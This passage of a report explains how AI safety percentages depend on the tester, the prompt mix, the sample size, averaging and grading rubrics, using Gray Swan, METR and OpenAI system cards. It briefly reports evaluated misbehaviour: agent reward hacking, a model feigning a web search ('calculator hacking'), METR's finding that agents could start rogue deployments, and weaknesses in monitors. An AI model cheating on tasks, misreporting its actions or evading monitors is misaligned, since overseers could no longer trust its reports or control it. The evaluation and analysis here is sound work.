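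Stewart and colleagues concede that a score that adds up separate behaviours "can still rank overall safety, and for some purposes that is enough". But it can't support a claim about any particular behaviour. A company that wants a general-purpose assistant could reasonably use HELM Safety to make a shortlist. A school choosing a chatbot for teenagers needs to know how each model handles self-harm, and a model can rank first overall without ranking first on that.

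The concession helps a public score much more than a private one. A doctor who hears that a baby's Apgar score is 7 knows which five signs went into it and can ask where the baby lost points. Readers of "98.5 percent" don't know what the developer added up or how it weighted each part, so they can't tell whether "overall" includes the harms they care about. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even their public benchmark, HELM Safety, can't be used to designate models as safe, because its tests don't cover every risk.

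Still, "no safety claim" is a little too strong if it means the number is worthless. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if people interpret them carefully. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that a test that fails to measure a broad attribute may still support a narrower claim. A reader who trusts the developer's honesty can accept that the model passed 98.5 percent of the company's test, and that it did better than its predecessor if the test stayed the same. But the reader can't conclude that the model is safe enough for their purpose without seeing the test or relying on someone trustworthy who has.

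## The case for relying on independent testers

People who can't inspect a test can rely on someone who has, or on a separate test run by someone with nothing to gain from the result. On this view, the main weakness of the hypothetical 98.5 percent score is that the company selling the model also chose the prompts, set the rules for passing and decided whether to announce the score. Publishing the prompts would directly help only the few readers with the time and skill to study them, and everyone else would still need an outsider's assessment.

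An outsider can also put every company's model through the same test, a comparison that even an honest developer can't offer if it tests only its own models. FAR AI gives this as a reason for its ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Knowing that a model has improved doesn't show whether it is secure by a common standard or how it compares with its competitors. FAR AI therefore built a toolkit that recombines the building blocks of known jailbreaks, ran several hundred thousand prompts and worked out what an attack on each model would cost.

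### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines five tests. Four are public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The harmful and harmless requests in the index cover the same types of harm.

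The first version of the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis has left data privacy for later because so much depends on context, and it plans to cover sexual images made without consent. The narrow scope makes the grades easier to defend, but a hospital can't use the index to find out whether a chatbot will reveal a patient's details.

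Because the final score is a mean weighted towards refusals, the size of the weight can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 percent and answers 95 percent. If refusals count double in an ordinary weighted average, B wins by 91.7 to 89.3. If they count triple, A wins by 91.75 to 91.25. Artificial Analysis reasonably justifies its emphasis on refusals by the seriousness of the harms, but a company that wants a help-desk assistant might prefer B under any weighting. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, so readers don't have to rely on the blended score alone.

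The testing conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, locally and without safety classifiers. The index is meant to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and an attacker who has downloaded a model can leave the classifiers out. But a business that runs an open-weight model behind good classifiers may have a safer product than the one tested. When a proprietary model scores better than an open-weight one, the developer's classifiers may account for part of the difference.

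### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, as the developer in the invented announcement does, but it publishes much more alongside its numbers. It describes its method, dates its measurements, keeps a public log of changes and promises to publish every result. The promise is important because a developer can usually leave out a score it dislikes. By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models.

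For weapons, the tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards. The attacks include both one-message jailbreaks and longer conversations. Another benchmark covers reward hacking, which here means cheating by an AI agent to complete an ordinary task, and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Three reports from November 2026 give these figures, where lower is better:

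| Model | Report date | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 18 November | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Models from the same company can differ a great deal. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google DeepMind model, cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice as often as Neon. A buyer who knows only that a company has a good safety record could easily choose the wrong model.

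Astra's 1.4 percent on chemical weapons has little in common with the 1.5 percent failure rate implied by the invented announcement, even though the numbers are close. Gray Swan's figure is the success rate of deliberate attacks on one dangerous subject. The developer's figure could come from plain requests on every subject in its policy, most of them far easier to handle.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. Across the 24 models in the challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes similarly large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models faring worst.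 Gaps this wide are useful to a buyer even if the exact percentages are somewhat off.

Independence removes a motive to flatter the model, but it doesn't make the test valid. Stewart and colleagues had HarmBench's prompts and individual results, so they could discover that it mixes copyright requests with dangerous ones. Nobody outside Gray Swan can examine its private items in the same way. A tester can at least disclose weaknesses in its test. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which describes the AILuminate test, lists errors by the grading model, the choice of prompts and random variation in responses as sources of substantial uncertainty. MLCommons adds that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk, only that it appears about as risky as a reference group of available models, or less so.

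### METR's access to Anthropic

Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan mostly judge models by their responses. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has inside access to one developer. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. If this works, the public gets a check on the developer without the release of sensitive information.

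The terms give METR considerable but not complete freedom. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

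Readers could soon see what redaction can do to a report when, on 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study is a detailed example of what deep access produces, though it didn't cover refusals. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff in Anthropic's offices between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data.

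METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a broader right than the narrow categories in the company's October announcement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

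The public therefore still gets a conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, and METR acknowledges that people have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. That is better than relying on Anthropic's judgement alone, but how much better depends on whether METR would have noticed a misleading claim and said so.

### When a developer and an outsider disagree

There is some evidence that it would. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator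 implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's statement agreed with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR barely disputed the number, but objected that "roughly two" would have told readers more than emphasising that it was below 2. Only someone with access to the private report could have pointed this out.

METR also estimated, from an index of benchmark scores, that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An outside figure can depend on the analyst's choices just as a developer's can, though METR reported how much its choices mattered.

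They disagreed more about what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Months earlier, METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Based on that report's evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, made the conclusion more credible. METR also recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options for Anthropic's staff surveys, and expected the company to revise the public report. A reader who trusted the original report because its conclusion turned out to be reasonable would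 have missed how weakly the report supported it.

Testers can disagree about a compliance percentage in the same ways. If an outside tester scored the invented model at 91 percent, the developer's 98.5 percent could still be an honest count. The outside tester may have written harder prompts, treated partial help as a failure, or tested the model without its usual filters. Readers would need to know both methods to work out why the scores differed, so the developer would still need to explain how it got its own.

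### Who pays the testers and who lets them in

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR met a stricter standard in the November study by taking no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive.

METR needs Anthropic's permission, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

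The November study gives this criticism some support. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, though disclosure doesn't remove the conflicts.

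METR's record partly answers the concern that testers will be lenient to keep their access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part. METR has also published vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. An organisation too afraid of losing access would probably have been gentler. Gyges is still right about authority, because Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access, so it seems to accept that the arrangement can't rely on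 goodwill permanently.

Another developer let evaluators publish after company review or possible redaction, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The Chinese developer Z.ai said it neither logs nor keeps evaluators' inputs and outputs, which would help testers keep their prompts private. Z.ai has worked on safety tests with an academy that answers to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Such a tester is independent of the company, but the government's interests may influence it.

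Testers who use only a public service have less to lose by annoying a developer, but they can have other ties to developers. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a risk taxonomy that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, both of which build models, and industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most. Gray Swan is one of those partners, so agreement between its tracker and the index is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected testers. None of this shows that anyone distorted a score, but a company could help choose the scope in good faith and still leave out the harms its products handle worst.

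Testers who need no special permission can criticise a developer more freely, but they usually see only the product's responses. Checking the developer's private evidence requires deeper access, which the developer can refuse. Companies also have a legitimate security reason to be careful about access. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

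Outside testers can also test a different system from the one people use. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in EconoTimes that an AI agent is a model combined with other software, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Someone who tests only the model may misjudge the agent. She also wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and consistent methods so that people can compare their results.

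Even a perfectly independent expert needs a claim clear enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could verify and no settled methods exist. A compliance percentage should be much easier to check. The developer could give an outside tester the prompts, rubric, responses and grades in confidence, and the tester could regrade a sample and report how often the verdicts changed. That would require far less access than METR had at Anthropic, and the prompts could stay secret from everyone else.

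## How the choice and number of test prompts set the figure

The choice of prompts can move a score by many points, and the number of prompts determines how much of the score could be luck. Regrading a sample of responses would reveal a lenient grader, but not that the developer had asked mostly easy questions.

### Easy prompts and hard prompts

Suppose the invented model never fails on easy prompts, such as a blunt request for a bomb recipe, and passes 85 percent of hard ones, such as a long conversation in which a harmful purpose emerges bit by bit. If 90 percent of the test prompts are easy, the score is

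0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 85 = 98.5 percent

If half the prompts are hard, the same model scores

0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 85 = 92.5 percent

A test of only hard prompts would give 85 percent. A developer that wanted to announce 99.5 percent could do so by making only one prompt in thirty hard, and both scores would be accurate counts.

The mix of easy and hard prompts can also give the weaker model the higher score. A competitor's model that passes every easy prompt and 90 percent of hard ones would score 95 percent on a test split evenly between the two. It would look worse than the model with 98.5 percent, although it is just as good on easy prompts and better on hard ones.

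The right mix of prompts depends on the test's purpose. Hard prompts are better for finding weaknesses, while a mix that matches what users send is better for estimating how often the model breaks the policy.

### One model on three test sets

OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking shows how much the choice of prompts can affect the score. OpenAI scored the same model on hard production conversations, simulated users and a sample of ordinary traffic. Each score below is the share of output that kept to policy, so higher is better.

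| Test set | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard conversations (nine categories) | 79.0% (harassment) | 100% (extremism; non-violent illicit behaviour) |
| Simulated adversarial users (three categories) | 97.7% (self-harm) | 98.5% (mental health; emotional reliance) |
| Sample resembling ordinary traffic (eleven categories) | 99.9529% (sexual content) | 99.9991% (extremism) |

On harassment, the model kept to the policy in 79.0 percent of the hard conversations, but OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of its outputs in ordinary traffic would do so. That is about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, roughly 1/450 of the failure rate on the hard test. A reader given only the 79.0 percent would think the model was often abusive, but the same reader might not suspect any trouble with harassment if given only the 99.9534 percent.

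The hard conversations are useful for finding weak spots and checking whether a new model has fixed them, but they can't give the rate of violations in normal use. The simulated users can't either, since few real people press a chatbot as persistently. The simulations can show how the model behaves when a conversation builds on its own earlier answers. This may be why self-harm, the only subject in all three test sets, has its lowest score in the simulations, at 97.7 percent, compared with 98.7 percent on the hard conversations. The comparison is rough because OpenAI graded every message from the model in the simulations but only the final response in the hard conversations.

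Only a sample of ordinary traffic can estimate how often violations occur. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's growing emphasis on such samples, and cares more about how often a model makes hateful statements in practice than about whether someone can trick it into making one. That priority is reasonable for hate speech but would be a poor one for nerve agents, where a single successful attempt might be enough to cause serious harm.

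### Can a sample of ordinary traffic predict real use?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the method behind the 99.9534 percent. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, pick the conversations at random, so nobody has to decide how many prompts should be hard. An AI grader checks the regenerated replies for a given fault, and the share in which it finds that fault becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

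The forecast rate of harassment violations was roughly right, but the rate rose instead of falling. In the system card, OpenAI put the older GPT-5.2 at about 56 violations per 100,000 outputs and expected about 47 from GPT-5.4. After release, Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 for GPT-5.4. Their revised forecast, made after the launch but before they looked at the results, was 36.5, which was further off.

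This is partly because the simulation undercounted harassment. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.2 in the same way, they got 37.6 violations per 100,000 replies, compared with 56.0 in its real traffic. The figures in the system card suggest that OpenAI had compared GPT-5.2's real replies with simulated replies from GPT-5.4, which would make the newer model look better than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares one simulation with another to avoid this kind of error.

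Simulation predicted large changes much better than the hard conversations did. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them, and the hard conversations in only seven. For example, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on hard conversations about violent wrongdoing, but its real violations fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, the rate the simulation had predicted. Of all 27 changes, including the smaller ones, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard conversations in 16.

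The simulation also failed to beat a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common in GPT-5.4 as it had been in GPT-5.2. Many rates had barely changed, which made that forecast hard to beat. The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product, and they think engineers can reduce those differences.

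Even a random sample represents only the pool it is drawn from. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attached files. A company that builds a product on the API therefore can't assume that the forecast applies to its users.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases. It estimates that about 56 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break the harassment policy. In the GPT-5.6 card, the corresponding estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, is 8.6. OpenAI changed the method so much between the two cards that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts, so the two estimates don't show that harassment fell by 85 percent. OpenAI did test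 the new version by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with that model's real traffic. The estimate for the typical category was off by a factor of 1.2.

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can sample public ones. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These estimates are weak evidence about any one model, but outsiders could use the same public conversations to compare models from different companies.

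### When a test becomes too easy

OpenAI has repeatedly replaced safety tests once nearly every model passed them. In early 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported a second, harder set of "challenge" prompts alongside the standard ones. Another test in the card used the 200 real conversations in each category that an automatic moderation tool had scored as most toxic. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI considered its standard tests "relatively saturated" and reported results on the hard production conversations instead. For the same release, it replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongReject, an existing benchmark, with one in which the attacker adapts over several turns.

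A high score may therefore mean only that a developer has kept an old test. Most models already pass more than 90 percent of the prompts in some of the public datasets that make up HELM Safety, so 98.5 percent on similar prompts would be unremarkable. A careful company that switches to harder prompts can also look worse. If its score drops from 98.5 to 92.5 percent while a competitor keeps its old test and announces 99 percent, a reader who sees only the 92.5 and the 99 will probably prefer the competitor.

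A test on which every model scores 100 percent can also miss a real decline in compliance. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100 percent on OpenAI's hard conversations about extremism. But Williams and colleagues found that, in real traffic, violations in this category rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The size of the increase is uncertain because the GPT-5.2 rate probably comes from only one or two flagged replies.

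Developers sometimes change a test without renaming it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 scored 83.7 percent on hard conversations about non-violent illicit behaviour. Seven weeks later, the GPT-5.5 card listed GPT-5.1 at 99.0 percent in the category of the same name. OpenAI says that it scores the latest versions of its older models and that results vary somewhat between runs, but it doesn't explain this jump. If the jump came from changes to the prompts or the grading, the failure rate fell from 16.3 to 1.0 percent without any improvement in the model.

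### Tests that share their source with the training data

A test can also be easy for one model because the developer trained that model on similar material. OpenAI made two prompt-injection tests from splits of its training data. In these tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8 percent of attacks hidden in material from connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and 97.8 percent of those hidden in the results of function calls.

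A split is one part of a larger collection of prompts. Developers often train a model on most of a collection and hold back the rest for testing, so that the model can't memorise the test prompts. But the same people or programs usually wrote both parts, which leaves the test open to distributional contamination, where test prompts resemble the training prompts so closely that the resemblance can raise the score.

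The effect on a headline figure is like that of easy prompts. Suppose the invented model resists every attack of a kind it met in training but only 90 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 85 percent of the test attacks are of the familiar kind, the score is

0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 90 = 98.5 percent

A real attacker who invents a new method would succeed 10% of the time, but the announcement implies 1% to 2%.

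Readers of the GPT-5.4 card could not have noticed the overlap if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. The GPT-5.5 card also reports a connector test score, 96.3 percent, but OpenAI doesn't say there whether the attacks came from training data. It may have removed the overlap, or it may have only stopped disclosing it. In later tests, OpenAI has made more effort to keep test attacks separate from training attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the automated attackers in its multi-turn jailbreak test were "quite different" from those it had used in training, which makes the improvement it found in that test better evidence of resistance to new attacks.

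### How much of the score could be luck

Even a well-chosen test uses only a sample of the possible prompts, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a developer drew many test sets in the same way and calculated a 95 percent interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the model's true pass rate on prompts of that kind.

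The textbook method for calculating an interval works badly when a test is small and the score is close to 100 percent. For 197 passes out of 200, it gives a range of 96.8 to 100.2 percent, although no model can pass more than 100 percent of a test. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of small AI tests, recommends a Bayesian interval or one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson's method for pass/fail results, after comparing several methods on simulated and real data. If p is the share of prompts passed, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the limits are

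(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The formula gives these ranges:

| Passes | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 197 of 200 | 98.5% | 95.7% to 99.5% |
| 1,970 of 2,000 | 98.5% | 97.9% to 98.9% |
| 19,700 of 20,000 | 98.5% | 98.3% to 98.7% |
| 200 of 200 | 100% | 98.1% to 100% |

With 200 prompts, the invented model's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.3 percent. The announcement would read the same if the test had used 20,000 prompts, but the true failure rate would then almost certainly be between 1.3 and 1.7 percent. An improvement from 97.0 to 98.5 percent compliance on 200 prompts could also easily be due to chance, because it is a drop from six failures to three.

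System cards often omit the number of prompts, but readers can sometimes work out a minimum from the scores. In the GPT-5.6 card, each of seven models has an extremism score of 1.000, 0.925, 0.962 or 0.981. The smallest test that could produce all four values has 53 graded responses, with zero, four, two and one failures respectively. The seven gore scores similarly fit a test of 65 responses. OpenAI doesn't state the size of either test, and both could be larger. But if the extremism test does have 53 responses, a single failure lowers a model's score by almost two percentage points, and even a perfect score has a confidence interval that extends down to 93.2 percent.

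These calculations assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. Near-duplicates don't, because a model that fails one wording of a request will often fail the next. Suppose a developer builds its 200 prompts by writing 20 requests and rewording each one until it has ten versions. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

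Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same request. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the versions always pass or fail together. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 prompts give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval around 98.5 percent then widens from 95.7–99.5 percent to roughly 88–99.8 percent.

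Test results often come in related groups. Anthropic's influence-operations suite uses each scenario for ten conversations, and OpenAI's simulated conversations yield several graded messages from the same exchange. Collecting several responses to each prompt also produces such groups. Testers can adjust the interval for them, but *Position* warns that the usual adjustment is also unreliable on small tests.

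A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If 90 percent of the prompts in a test of 20,000 are easy, the interval is 98.3 to 98.7 percent, yet the same model would score 92.5 percent if half the prompts were hard. Adding prompts in the same mix would narrow the interval but not move it closer to 92.5. OpenAI's harassment forecast had a similar problem. Williams and colleagues checked it against roughly 700,000 real conversations, so the sampling error in the rate they measured is less than ten violations per 100,000 replies in either direction. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the revised forecast of 36.5 violations per 100,000 replies and the measured 63.4.

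### What an average can hide

The prompts may be numerous, varied and new to the model, and one serious weakness can still disappear in the average. Suppose a test has 20 equally large categories, and the model passes every prompt in 19 of them but only 70 percent in the last:

(19 × 100 + 70) ÷ 20 = 98.5 percent

This model may be excellent if its weak category is spam, but if it fails three in ten prompts about suicide, it is unfit for teenagers. With 1,000 prompts in each category, the overall interval is again 98.3 to 98.7 percent, so it does not reveal the problem.

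On a small test, just a few bad responses can produce this pattern. If 200 prompts are split evenly among 20 categories, each category has ten, and the three failures behind a score of 98.5 percent could all be in one of them. The Wilson interval for seven passes out of ten is 40 to 89 percent, so even the developer would know little about how serious the weakness was.

Refusal rates can differ nearly tenfold between subjects within a single test. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused 28.2 percent of 1,001 Kazakh prompts overall, but the rate ranged from 5.5 to 53.8 percent across the eleven categories. These rates aren't safety scores, because many of the prompts are harmless questions that a child might ask, such as whether it is normal to feel dizzy on standing up.

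GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, passed at least 95 percent of OpenAI's hard conversations in seven of eight categories, but only 60 percent in the eighth, gore. A simple average of the eight scores, which OpenAI doesn't publish, would be 92.8 percent. Readers may disagree about how much the gore score matters. Thezvi doesn't object to gore that a user asks for, but treats the score as a warning sign because a company that can't control gore may be having trouble with something else.

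The choice of categories can also change an average. GPT-5.4 averages 93.6 percent across the nine categories of hard conversations, with its lowest score, 79.0, in harassment. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged harassment into the hate category because the two overlapped. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have exactly the same scores in the merged category as they had for hate alone in the previous card, so the harassment results seem to have been dropped. Leaving out harassment raises GPT-5.4's average in its own card from 93.6 to 95.4 percent, with no change to the model.

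## How the definition of refusal and the grader set the figure

The same responses can get very different scores depending on what the developer counts as a pass and how accurately the grader applies that rule.

### One response under several rubrics

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives the mild example of a user who asks about buying gum and walking out with earbuds in their bag without paying for the earbuds. The paper's ideal answer declines, mentions the law and suggests saving up. Suppose the invented model instead replies that it can't help anyone steal, then adds that shops often put security tags only on their more expensive stock.

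If a response says "I can't help" but still includes something useful to a thief, a grader that searches for refusal wording will pass it, while one that checks for anything useful to a thief will fail it.

Graders can reasonably disagree about how to apply other rubrics. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label responses on a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance. They counted level 3 and above as harmful. Level 2 includes responses that avoid direct compliance or give incomplete information, while level 3 includes responses that give some relevant information with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions. The earbuds response could reasonably be placed at either level, but it would pass at level 2 and fail at level 3.

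Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the verdict also depends on what the user has said. The model may give a broad overview of well-known criminal methods, such as those of car thieves, but should politely refuse once the user has made a harmful intention clear. The remark about security tags would probably fail here but pass if a novelist had asked for it. A grader therefore has to read the prompt as well as the response.

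Differences like these can move a headline figure a long way. Suppose the invented model answers 1,000 harmful prompts as follows:

| Type of response | Number | Refusal wording | Strict content check | Lenient content check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 825 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refusal, then adjacent detail | 60 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Safe general answer that declines nothing | 100 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
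| Full help with the harm | 15 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Score** | **1,000** | **88.5%** | **92.5%** | **98.5%** |

The developer could announce any of the three scores without miscounting a single response.

Real models show the same gap between refusing and being safe. In their Chinese-language test, Yang and colleagues counted responses that contained refusal keywords and separately labelled each response as safe, unsafe or disputed. By the keyword count, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 11.9 percent of requests and Kimi-K2.5 refused 31.7 percent. But 76.4 percent of DeepSeek's responses were safe, compared with 71.6 percent of Kimi's, so ranking the two by refusals would have put the less safe model first.

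Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and says this lets it see a wider range of possible failures. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5 on single harmful requests, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to prompts about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give practical details. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described how to make the injection safer. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use.

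Strict grading is a sensible way to look for problems, but it makes the company's models look worse than those of a developer that grades more leniently. Some of the flagged responses may also not have been mistakes, since a nurse at a needle exchange might give similar advice.

Grading rules can also differ within one company. Anthropic grades its longer test conversations with a separate rubric for each area of risk and warns readers not to compare scores across areas. A pooled figure of 98.5 percent may average results graded under quite different rules.

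### From refusals to safe completions

Developers have also changed the type of response they want. OpenAI used to train its models to answer fully the prompts they judged safe and refuse the rest. This made a model's behaviour depend heavily on how the user phrased a request. Yuan and colleagues asked the older model o3 for the same electrical details of lighting fireworks from a distance, once in neutral wording and once in more suspicious wording. o3 answered the neutral request in full and flatly refused the other.

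For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completion training, which concentrates on what the response contains. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises on further prompts, and two other models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two:

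reward = helpfulness × safety

In a hypothetical example, detailed instructions for a crime might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving an overall score of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, giving 0.1 overall. A refusal that explains the problem and directs the user to licensed professionals might score 0.6 overall. The helpfulness score counts such indirect help, so a refusal that offers it scores higher than a bare one.

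OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. The criterion used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the response would meaningfully facilitate harm.

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines, while a safe-completion rate measures how often it stays within the policy. If a model stops refusing questions about how car thieves work and starts giving the broad overview that the new policy allows, its refusal rate falls but its safe-completion rate does not. A reader therefore can't tell whether a model has become safer by comparing its old refusal rate with its new safe-completion rate.

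Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Because those two models differ in many ways, the researchers also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, the new method improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline on those about illegal activity.

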